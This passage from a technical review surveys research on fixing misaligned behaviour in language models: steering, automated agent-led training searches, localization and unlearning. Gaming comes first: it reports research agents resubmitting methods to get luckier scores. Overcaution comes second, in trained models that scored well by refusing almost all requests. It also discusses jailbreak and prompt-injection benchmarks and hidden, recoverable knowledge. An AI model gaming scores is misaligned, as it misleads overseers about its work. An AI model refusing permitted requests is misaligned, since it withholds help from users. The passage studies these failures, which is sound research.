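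The linear model also suggests a drawback. If the added vector supplies 0.8 of the required output of 1, training has to supply only 0.2, and the weights end at $(0.04, 0.08)$. Once the vector is removed, the output is 0.16 on unrelated requests, which is desirably low, but only 0.2 on coding requests. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiment, steering gave the lowest rate of broad misalignment but also lost more than a third of the narrow behaviour. Steering did more harm with reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own answers. Training raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%, but adding an "evil" vector at the same strength as before lowered it to 38%. Ordinary data and inoculation did no harm there.

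In concept ablation fine-tuning, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) remove the direction during training instead of adding it. In the linear model, setting $x_2$ to zero during training leaves only $x_1$ to learn from, so the weights end at $(1, 0)$ and the behaviour stays confined to code. This ideal result requires that the developer has found the right direction and that the narrow task does not need it. Kaczér and colleagues did not include this method, so their comparison does not show how it would rank.

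On this evidence, selected ordinary data is the best default, because it kept the narrow behaviour and prevented nearly as much misalignment as steering did. But Kaczér and colleagues designed that method themselves and measured success with the small set of questions that Domingues and colleagues criticise.

### Letting AI agents search for the training method

People designed all these remedies and tested them a few at a time. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a much larger search by AI agents, carried out partly at Anthropic. For each of ten failures, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, wrote training programs, and saw one another's results. Each program could train a small open model of two to seven billion parameters for about half an hour on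 one GPU. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | Test the agents never saw |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | Repeated pressure over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | A new family of jailbreaks |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | An agent that uses tools |
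| Power seeking | Harmful or covert grabs for advantage | New text-adventure games |
| Deception | Stating known falsehoods under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Claims that a source does not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting demographic group shape the text | Scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | Cases under European data law |
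| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the user's goal | Games that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once for each failure. Each benchmark score is the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closes. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, however well it does on the others.

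For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the unseen test. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced nearly every failure in Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke another. In its summary, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. This comparison favours the agents because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 researchers had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise an idea after testing it.

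#### The methods that worked

More than half of the 1,601 methods used supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. Most of the rest used preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. The agents usually settled on one approach for each failure. They used preference optimisation in 95% of their methods against power seeking. They combined safety training with changes to the model's refusal direction against jailbreaks. They added a KL penalty or some ordinary instruction data in 63% of all methods to protect the model's other abilities.

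An agent had to deal with underspecification when it developed the best method against deception. Training a small Gemma model to ignore pressure and state what it believes might also teach it to contradict anything a user adds. The agent therefore wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in one statement, which was true in one prompt and false in the other. The model had to continue from the true statement and correct the false one, so always contradicting the user no longer fitted the examples. Other examples contained harmless formatting instructions that the model had to obey. The agent trained a rank-8 adapter only on the attention blocks, using about 2,000 to 2,600 examples with answers taken mostly from the model's own output.

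For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues reran the search with some methods forbidden. The best score was 4.5% when the agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, on any data they could construct, and 18.7% when they could also add a KL term that pulled the model towards a frozen copy of itself. With no methods forbidden, it was 26.4%. The winning method first steered the frozen copy away from sycophancy, then trained the model to match it, so the KL term both limited how far the model moved and made it less sycophantic. Each condition had only one run, on one small model, but the gap suggests that the form of the objective can matter more than the data.

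#### How they checked for side effects

Every method had to pass three tests of general ability: 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. But a method failed only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. With so few questions, a score had to drop by more than about 11 to 13 points to count as a failure.

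Smaller drops did occur. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and the method against reward hacking lost 10 points on GSM8K. MMLU scores did not fall for eight of the ten. Anthropic's summary therefore overstates the result when it says that the fixes did not degrade capabilities. The later version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), says that the methods "largely" preserve capabilities, and its title no longer includes the word "reliably".

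The later version also shows how much the choice of tests matters. When agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, they closed 70.9% of the gap on it but only 2.0% of the gap on a related benchmark, and performance on another got worse. Agents that worked on one jailbreak benchmark could score highly by making the model refuse almost everything. The worst such model complied with only 6% of harmless requests and was rejected under a separate limit on refusals.

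In a longer experiment, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harm together in a 32-billion-parameter model. Reducing one kind of harm rarely made another significantly worse. The main trade-off was with helpfulness. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6, while another scored 48.0 but made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Of the 73 methods that failed a check, 69 failed the one for refusing harmless requests.

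Chen and colleagues also found that the agents tried to cheat in 39 of the 1,601 cases, most often by resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of the reported methods came from these attempts. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before using such a method partway through training.

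## Does finding where a behaviour is computed show where to intervene?

Finding the parts of a network that produce a behaviour does not reliably show where to intervene. One reason to look for those parts is to change only them, since fine-tuning the whole model can also alter behaviour that the developer never meant to change. When researchers have intervened at the located site and compared the result with the same kind of intervention elsewhere, other sites have often worked about as well, and some clearly located behaviours have hardly changed.

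### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to choose the layers that ROME edits, damages the model's input and then repairs one piece of the computation at a time, to see which pieces bring the right answer back. Hase and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The method needs three runs:

1. Run the model normally and record its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
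2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell what the subject is. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noised run, but at one token and one layer put back the activation recorded in the first run. The later layers then compute as usual from this mixture.

If the third run brings back the right answer, the restored activation carried information about it. The tracing effect is the recovered share of the lost probability:

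$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{normal}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring one activation raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.40, the effect would be 0.399/0.922, or 0.43. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of these effects. The map is somewhat imprecise about which layer matters because researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together. Hase and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of five layers at a time and scored each layer by the largest effect at any token.

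A high score means that the information was present in those activations, but that layer's weights may not store the fact, because an MLP block in layer 15 computes its output from the results of earlier layers.

Restoring a part can also lead to a different conclusion from removing it, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Navigating by Old Maps*. Suppose that either of two heads can supply the word "Seattle". Removing one has no effect, because the other still supplies it, but restoring either one in the noised run brings the answer back. Ablation therefore tends to miss parts that have a backup. If the model needs both heads, removing either one stops it from answering "Seattle", but restoring only one does nothing, so tracing tends to miss parts that work only in combination.

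### Does tracing show which layer to edit?

Meng and colleagues compared tracing with editing only on averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues were the first to test the link directly on individual facts, using 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completed correctly. Tracing located many of these outside the early and middle layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit to layer 6 should work best on the facts that tracing locates around layer 6.

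ROME edits at layer 6 were very slightly less successful on facts with a larger tracing effect at that layer (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues then tried to predict the rewrite score of each edit from the layer edited, the tracing effect at that layer, or both. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

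ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Most of the variance that the layer explains therefore probably comes from the gap between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to predict. But the result also held for the paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, for a second dataset, for GPT-2 XL, and when facts were located by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. The neighbourhood result means that editing at the layers tracing identified did not protect similar facts any better.

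Inserting a new fact may be a poor test, since the new fact doesn't have to be stored where the old one was. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four variants of the task that are closer to tracing. Their example is the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain.

| Task | Input | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard edit | Normal prompt | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal prompt | Make the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noised |
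| Fact erasure | Normal prompt | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal prompt | Make "Spain" even more likely |
| Fact forcing | Prompt with a noised subject | Make "Spain" likely in spite of the noise |

These edits used ROME, MEMIT, or fine-tuning of either one layer or five. This time the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest for fact forcing by fine-tuning, where fact forcing uses the same noised input as tracing. Even there, a developer would have done better to ignore the traces and always edit an early or middle layer.

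Hase and colleagues hypothesise that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, a change in one layer can outweigh what other layers contribute. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 4 logits to "France" when the prompt is about Paris. An edit at layer 6 that adds 10 logits to "Italy" puts "Italy" 6 logits ahead, although the old contribution is still there. An edit at layer 6 can also "erase" the fact by subtracting 5 logits from "France". Hase and colleagues note a difficulty with this hypothesis. Swapping whole layers of a transformer badly damages the model, so we would expect it to matter where information enters the stream.

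Tracing was still useful for choosing which token to edit. It pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it edits the representation there than at other tokens. Both datasets consist of short English prompts about simple facts, and both models are small by current standards.

### Do the located attention heads work better than random ones?

Inference-time intervention (Li et al., 2023) steers a model towards truthful answers through a small number of attention heads. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated the method on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

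The method first runs the model on questions with truthful and false answers and records the output of every head. It trains a probe on each head to distinguish the two kinds of answer, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. When the model later writes an answer, the software changes the output $o_h$ of each selected head:

$$o_h' = o_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h u_h$$

The direction $u_h$ points from the average output on false answers to the average output on truthful ones, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the outputs along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Wang and Veitch used judge models to score the answers for truthfulness and informativeness, then multiplied the two average scores so that a model could not do well just by declining to answer.

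The 16 selected heads did much better than 16 random sets of the same size, many of which had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This initially suggested that location matters a great deal, but the comparison may have been unfair because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the vectors. A head with a poor probe also gets a noisy vector, so intervening on it may fail because of the vector rather than the location.

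Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best change they could find for each set of heads. They used pairs of answers and made the truthful answer more likely relative to the false one, up to a limit. The trained change was a rank-one adapter in each layer, which could write to the residual stream only through the chosen heads $S$:

$$r' = r + (a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

Here $r$ is the stream without the change, $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the stream. Training determines $a$ and $b_h$. As in any rank-one adapter, $a \cdot o$ sets the strength of the change at each token.

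With trained changes, the selected heads did about as well as an adapter trained on all the heads, but so did many of the random sets, including ones that had been useless before. Wang and Veitch then drew 24 single heads at random and trained a change for each. Five of them matched the adapter trained on all the heads, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

If that sample is representative, around 200 of the 1,024 heads would match full training, although with only 24 draws the true number could easily be half or twice that. The other 19 heads did not match it, so the choice of head does matter. The "single-head" changes are also less local than they sound. They write through one head, but in the equation their strength $a \cdot o$ depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer.

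*LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) reports that the choice of heads does matter. The method first multiplies the output of every head by a trainable scaling factor. It trains these factors on a few hundred examples of the task, with a penalty that keeps most factors small, and selects the 3% of heads with the largest factors. It then discards the factors and trains a fixed vector to add to the output of each selected head. The table gives the reported accuracy on TruthfulQA, in percent, counting an answer as correct when the model gives the truthful option the highest probability.

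| Vectors and heads | Gemma-7B | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.5 | 28.4 | 29.1 |
| Inference-time intervention | 29.7 | 33.4 | 32.7 |
| Trained vectors, random heads | 55.2 | 46.6 | 54.3 |
| Trained vectors, heads chosen by probes | 56.7 | 57.1 | 56.5 |
| Trained vectors, heads chosen by LoFiT | 60.5 | 58.1 | 56.7 |

Selecting the heads added 2 to 12 points over choosing them at random. Training the vectors added far more, and trained vectors at random heads easily beat inference-time intervention at the heads chosen by probes. The two studies agree on this point.

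Yin and colleagues also tuned vectors for one task on heads selected for another. In Llama 2-7B, this lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA from 58.1% to about 46%, no better than with random heads. Using heads selected for the task also helped on a test of reasoning from counterfactual facts. On puzzles about family relationships, it made little difference, and in the 13-billion-parameter model random heads worked slightly better. Averaged over the three tasks and three models, the score was 73.4% with LoFiT's heads and 69.4% with random heads.

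Part of the disagreement may come from how the results were measured. The heads chosen by probes had a slight advantage when Wang and Veitch scored multiple-choice answers instead of free text. Yin and colleagues used only tasks with short answers, which they list as a limitation. They also used constant vectors, while Wang and Veitch let the strength vary with the activations. Varying the strength may have made it easier to compensate for a poor site.

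LoFiT also uses a different criterion to choose heads. It first does a short trial run of training and keeps the heads that change most, rather than those that already distinguish truth from falsehood. This is closer to a test of the planned intervention.

### Why can a clearly located decision resist steering?

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studies mistakes that happen at a single token. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B was calculating a determinant and wrote a minus sign where a plus belonged. Every other step was correct, but the answer came out as 323 instead of 83.

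Researchers collected 3,253 right and wrong solutions from five models on two tasks, determinants of 4 × 4 matrices and integration by parts. They replayed each solution up to the sign and used the logit lens to compare the scores of plus and minus after every layer. They took the decision to happen at the layer where the sign the model wrote had its largest lead. In every model and both tasks, this lead peaked in the last quarter of the network for at least 70% of the errors.

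For each model, they then calculated a "minus" direction and subtracted it at the late layers that contributed most to the sign. They chose the layers, the direction and the pass criteria using 1,000 cases and kept the other 2,253 for testing. The table combines the results from both sets, at the greatest subtraction strength they used.

| Model | Determinant errors decided in the last quarter | Minus signs flipped in wrong determinants | Minus signs flipped in wrong integrals | Correct minus signs broken in determinants |
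|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 54% | 59% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 76% | 63% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 37% | 42% |

On the held-out cases alone, success ranged from 4% for Phi-4 to 93% (13 of 14) for Llama on integrals. A random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 cases, so the flips depended on the minus direction. Before the final test, Agarwal and colleagues predicted that Phi-4, which had the most sharply located decision, would respond least.

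The last column shows why the intervention would be useless as a repair. The direction represents minus signs in general, so subtracting it removes correct ones as well as wrong ones. In Llama, subtracting it broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of 72 correct plus signs.

Phi-4's behaviour was hard to change partly because its margins were so large. Where it wrote a minus instead of a plus in a determinant, the minus led by a median of 17.8 logits, or odds of about 50 million to one. Lowering that lead by several logits doesn't change the sign.

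The other reason is redundancy. About 15 late MLP layers in Phi-4 contributed to the sign, whereas other models relied mainly on a handful. Replacing the outputs of the 15 largest contributors with their averages lowered the lead by only 1.34 logits, less than one would expect if the computation were simply split among those layers. Either other parts of the network also write the sign, or later layers compensate for the change through self-repair. Even when Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the strength separately for each case, they could flip only about half.

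They also propose that the type of mechanism predicts how well steering works. Some layers push towards a minus sign regardless of the right answer, and subtraction should work well on these. Others strengthen whichever sign the model is already about to write, and steering should work less well on them. Their results fit this poorly. Llama's layer 79 is the clearest example of the second type, yet Llama was among the easiest models to steer. Ablation did not reliably predict how well steering works either. Removing the sign direction from the five main layers together had almost no effect in Mistral-Small, where steering worked well.

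The study compares location only coarsely. In every model, most of the errors peaked in the last quarter of the layers, which is ten layers in Phi-4. Location measured this way hardly varied, so it could not have predicted results that varied a great deal. Four of the five models also determined the sign late on plain subtraction problems that they nearly always got right, so this may just be how these models write signs.

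Phi-4 is not hard to steer in general, either. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) steered it and four other models in a simple agent task in *Human Interventions as Labels*. The agent receives a request such as "ship the draft addressed to Sam" and a list of three items, and must either act or ask a question. All five models sometimes asked which draft the user meant when only one fitted the request.

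Zavattari and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict whether the model would ask. They then changed the activation $h$ at the last token of the prompt along the probe's direction $d$, which has length 1:

$$h' = h + (t - h \cdot d)\,d$$

This is directional ablation with the reading set to $t$ instead of zero. If the average reading is $m_{\text{act}}$ when the model acts and $m_{\text{ask}}$ when it asks, the stronger of the two settings was $t = m_{\text{act}} + (m_{\text{act}} - m_{\text{ask}})$, which goes past the average for acting by the full difference between the two averages.

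At the best layer, this turned 72% to 100% of the held-out unnecessary questions into actions, including all 24 in Phi-4. Random directions flipped at most 1 case in 74, but Zavattari and colleagues tested them only at the milder setting, $t = m_{\text{act}}$, where those directions barely moved the activations. At that setting, the real direction flipped 75% of cases in Phi-4 but only 12% to 20% in the other models.

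Phi-4 may have been easy to steer here because its decisions were close. It asked needless questions on 36% of clear requests, compared with 84% to 90% for the other models, and in those cases its activations were much nearer the boundary between clear and ambiguous requests. How well steering works seems to depend on the behaviour and how close the decision is at least as much as on the model.

The same experiment also located a signal that was useless for intervention. A second probe could detect from the activations whether a request was really ambiguous, and in four of the five models it was usually right even when the model asked a needless question. Zavattari and colleagues set this signal firmly to "clear" in two models, which removed 1 of 74 needless questions in one and none of 76 in the other. A developer who trained the model to recognise ambiguity better would have been trying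 to improve something it could already do.

### Does it help to train only the located parts?

Researchers also use location to decide which weights to train and which to freeze. Chen and colleagues tested whether this works when the parts that matter may change during training. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment, while also training the models to keep their ability on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. At regular steps they searched again for the circuit behind the new task. Their unit was the single weight matrix, and they measured the effect $I$ of every connection between two matrices on the output. The distance between the circuits before and after training is

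$$\text{distance} = \sum_{i \to j}\big|\,I_{\text{before}}(i \to j) - I_{\text{after}}(i \to j)\,\big|$$

with the effects rescaled so that different tasks are comparable.

The circuits changed substantially on every task, even when Chen and colleagues trained only on examples that the model already answered correctly. Connections in the attention blocks usually changed more than those in the MLP blocks.

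Chen and colleagues then compared three ways of fine-tuning Mistral-7B. One trained all the matrices, another trained only the 800 that the circuit search had picked out, and the last trained 800 random ones, drawn from attention and MLP blocks in the same proportions as the located ones. Training only the located matrices gave higher accuracy than training all of them. But training the random ones did about as well, so the benefit probably came from training fewer weights.

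Chen and colleagues repeated the arithmetic experiment with between 500 and 4,000 matrices. Arithmetic accuracy stayed between 0.71 and 0.76 for the located matrices and between 0.72 and 0.75 for the random ones. They report that the located matrices start to do better at around 3,000, but by then they make up nearly 80% of the total, and the differences are only one or two percentage points.

They think a search before training finds the parts that matter at that point, so other parts that the model would have come to use are frozen. To check this, they trained a model freely, located the circuit in the result, and then started again from the original weights, training only those parts. This did clearly better on arithmetic. The method is impractical because it requires a full training run first, but the result suggests that the problem is the timing of the search, not the restriction on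 training. They add that locating circuits may still help where the circuits change less during training, as with factual knowledge. When they removed biological knowledge from a model, targeting the located matrices worked slightly better than targeting random ones.

Zavattari and colleagues tried to make their correction permanent in the same way. For each model, they used the same corrections to train two LoRA adapters, one only on the layers around the site where steering had worked and the other on all layers. To pass, an adapter had to reduce needless questions enough to halve both the number of times a simulated supervisor stepped in and the supervisor's total workload. It could lose at most 10 of about 100 necessary questions and 5 points on a test of general ability. They repeated the procedure three times for every model except gemma-2-2b.

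| Model | Located layers only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Passed 3 of 3 | Failed 3 of 3, losing 11 to 14 necessary questions |
| gemma-2-2b | Failed, never asking at all | Passed |
| OLMo-3-7B | Failed 3 of 3, losing 12 to 15 necessary questions | Passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Failed 3 of 3, losing 51 to 92 necessary questions | Passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | Passed 1 of 3 | Passed 3 of 3 |

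Steering worked at the located site in all five models, but training only that site was reliably better than training all layers in just one. On Qwen, the adapter restricted to the site was an improvement because the adapter on all layers made the model ask too few questions and repeat ones the user had already answered. On gemma, the adapter on all layers did better.

Varying the number of adapted layers on gemma suggests a reason for the collapse. With 3 layers, the adapter could not learn the corrections. With 8 to 12, it fit them by learning the crude rule "never ask". With 18 of the 26 layers, it learned to act on clear requests and still ask about ambiguous ones. Fine-tuning often doesn't determine which of several rules a model will learn, and restricting the layers on gemma favoured the wrong one. On Qwen, 8 of 36 layers were enough.

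Zavattari and colleagues tried twice to predict which models would suit restricted training. Their first rule used the angle between the directions for asking and for the general style of asking, and their second used the depth of the best layer for steering. They wrote down both rules in advance, but the rules failed on new models, and they chose not to fit a third. They did not train an adapter on an equal number of layers elsewhere in the network, so, given what Chen and colleagues found, the success on Qwen could come from training fewer layers rather than from training those particular layers.

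### What location does predict

In these studies, searching for the right site was most useful when the search resembled the planned intervention. Zavattari and colleagues searched by steering at several layers on their training examples, and the best layer also worked for steering on new examples. In Qwen, the same change flipped no cases at layers 12 and 20, 23% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 28. This search did not predict whether training at that site would work. LoFiT chose its heads with a trial run of training, and those heads were better places to train. Tracing came closest to predicting whether an edit would succeed in fact forcing, the task most similar to tracing.

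This pattern appears in a few studies with different models and measures, and there is at least one exception. Yin and colleagues also tried selecting heads by training the added vectors on all of them and keeping the heads with the largest vectors. This resembles the final step more closely than scaling does, but it averaged 69.9%, compared with 73.4% for scaling. They suspect that scaling is less prone to overfitting because it can only strengthen or weaken what a head already produces.

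Knowing where a behaviour is computed can also rule out places to intervene. Steering before the model has formed a decision may have no effect, as at Qwen's layer 12, and ROME works worst in the last layer. The remaining range may still be wide. On Phi-4, steering flipped every unnecessary question at each site tested from layer 22 to layer 34.

The place where a behaviour is computed is a reasonable first candidate for intervention, but only a trial of the actual intervention can confirm that intervening there works. Some trials can need few resources, since a weak version of a change may predict the effects of a stronger one.

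### Why a successful edit is weak evidence of location

Researchers often argue in the other direction. They find a candidate site, intervene there, and take the resulting change in behaviour as confirmation that the behaviour is located there. How much a success should count depends on how often the same intervention would succeed somewhere else. If $L$ is the claim that the behaviour is located at the site and $S$ is a successful intervention, Bayes' rule gives

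$$\frac{P(L \mid S)}{P(\text{not } L \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid L)}{P(S \mid \text{not } L)} \times \frac{P(L)}{P(\text{not } L)}$$

Suppose an edit succeeds 99% of the time at the layer that stores a fact and 96% of the time at other layers, which is roughly what ROME's scores in GPT-J suggest. A successful edit then multiplies the odds that the edited layer stores the fact by 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03. A researcher who was 10% confident that the layer stores the fact should become 10.3% confident.

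Editing a single attention head is more demanding, but Wang and Veitch matched full training at 5 of 24 randomly chosen heads. Even if editing the right head always worked, a success would multiply the odds of having found it by only 24/5, or 4.8, and raise the same researcher's confidence from 10% to about 35%. They conclude that a successful edit shows only that editing that site can change the behaviour.

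The usual control, which substitutes random directions, does not show that the site matters. Agarwal and colleagues found that random directions flipped almost no signs, but this showed only that the direction mattered. To show that the site matters, researchers have to compare it with random sites and optimise the intervention equally hard at each. When Wang and Veitch did this for the heads chosen for inference-time intervention, those heads no longer looked special.

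A failed intervention is also weak evidence against a location. Steering Phi-4 at the layers that contributed most to the sign left nearly every sign unchanged, but the lead was 17.8 logits, so this would happen even if those were the right layers.

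## Can knowledge be removed rather than hidden?

A model that no longer states a fact may still hold it in its weights. Hiding someone's phone number may be enough if a developer only wants the model to stop giving it out in ordinary use, but not if the developer releases the weights or sells access to fine-tuning, because other people can then train the model until the number comes back. Most methods for making a trained model unlearn something mostly hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The methods that come closer to removal either change the original training or require a lot of further training.

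### A test for removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by imagining that a fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 instead, and a developer trained a model on that history and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning really removes the date, nobody can tell from the final weights which of the two years the model had learned. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Removal then means

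$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition only makes sense for facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

We can't calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use an indirect test:

1. Collect facts that give no clue to one another, and split them into a training set $T$ and a test set $V$.
2. Make the model unlearn both sets.
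3. Fine-tune it briefly on $T$ alone.
4. Ask it about $V$.

Because $T$ reveals nothing about $V$, any improvement on $V$ beyond guessing must come from information that was still in the weights. The result is a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

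The questions were multiple choice with four options, so a model that had lost all the relevant knowledge would still get about a quarter of them right by guessing. Even complete removal would therefore give a recovery rate of 25% or more.

A simpler relearning test trains the model on the unwanted material itself and measures how quickly its performance returns. Any model will learn the material eventually, so the speed means little without a comparison. The best comparison is a model that never saw the material.

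### Why the usual objectives hide knowledge

To unlearn something, a developer needs a forget set, which contains examples of the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set, which contains examples of what the model should keep. The simplest objective raises the loss on one while keeping it low on the other:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

This method is called gradient difference. The constant $\alpha$ sets how heavily training penalises damage to everything else. One problem is that the loss, $-\log p$, has no upper limit. Lowering the probability $p$ of an unwanted answer from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the loss as much as lowering it from 1 to 0.01, so training keeps reducing $p$ long after the answer has disappeared from the output. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, avoid this in one experiment by minimising $-\log(1-p)$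 instead, which falls by only about 0.01 when $p$ drops from 0.01 to 0.0001. Another option, negative preference optimisation, treats the unwanted answers as the rejected examples in preference training.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) scrambles the activations instead of changing the output directly. If $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation vector at a chosen layer and $h_0(x)$ is the same vector in the original model, the objective is roughly

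$$\mathcal{L} = \|h_\theta(x_{\text{forget}}) - r\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h_\theta(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_0(x_{\text{retain}})\|^2$$

where $r$ is a fixed vector in a random direction. The first term makes the activations on unwanted text meaningless to later layers, and the second keeps the activations on other text as they were.

All these objectives depend on outputs or activations, and none of them measures what the weights still contain. A small model shows why this matters. Suppose a network stores 100 yes-or-no facts as numbers $f_i$, each 1 or −1, and a shared weight $g$, initially 1, passes them to the output:

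$$y_i = g f_i$$

We now train the network to make every output zero by minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i y_i^2$. All 100 facts push $g$ down, but only fact $i$ pushes on $f_i$. With small steps, gradient descent lowers $g^2$ and $\sum_i f_i^2$ by the same amount. When $g$ reaches zero, $\sum_i f_i^2$ has fallen only from 100 to 99, so each stored fact still has 99.5% of its original strength. Retraining on a handful of the facts raises $g$ again, which also restores the answers to the rest.

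Real networks have no single weight like $g$, but Deeb and Roger's results are similar. They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B, and retrained the model on 628 facts before testing it on another 157. For knowledge from the original training, such as the years of major events, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. They had limited the damage to the model's other abilities, which might have weakened the unlearning. But even when they made RMU strong enough to ruin the model's general accuracy, retraining recovered most of the facts about dates.

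The recovery rate for invented birthdays, which the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning, was still high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods, not far above guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially. Many unlearning benchmarks begin by fine-tuning a model on invented facts, so they may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on ordinary knowledge.

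A low recovery rate does not prove removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some of them might not uncover the rest. To see how much this test could miss, Deeb and Roger trained only the early layers of a model on birthdays, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the later layers. Accuracy fell to 35% on those birthdays and was 82% on the ones the model was meant to keep. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. This is reassuring, though the birthdays were hidden in a fairly simple way.

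In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning lasts when a model's outputs match those of a model that never learned the unwanted material. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and another of the same design on only the English text. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its output probabilities almost exactly matched those of the English-only model on text in both languages. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern when the unwanted ability was multiplication and division. Tests of ordinary outputs could not have distinguished these models before the Korean training, so the difference must lie in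 the weights they started from.

### Does it help to change the right weights?

If training closes a shared path to the answer, one remedy would be to change only the weights that store the answer. Guo and colleagues tried this with facts about which sport an athlete plays. They relied on an account of factual recall in which MLP blocks in one range of layers look up the sport and add it to the residual stream, and later components extract it and write the answer. They expected causal tracing, which scores a component by its effect on the output, to favour the extraction step. To find the lookup step, they instead trained probes to predict the sport from the activations at every layer, and chose the MLP blocks where the probes' accuracy rose fastest.

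They then fine-tuned only those blocks to give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport. This was strictly an edit, and they measured forgetting by whether the old answer disappeared. They also ran a version with pure unlearning. After retraining on the true sports of half the athletes, the edited models recovered about 20% of the lost accuracy on the other half. Models edited at the components chosen by causal tracing recovered as much as 63%. Probes could still read the old sport almost perfectly in the early layers of those models, but found it much less often in the models edited at the lookup layers.

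This relearning result covers three models but only one task, with just 16 athletes split into halves of eight. On CounterFact facts, retraining recovered nothing, regardless of which components the researchers had edited. In another task, they changed the sport of every basketball player, so retraining on half the players revealed the answer for the rest.

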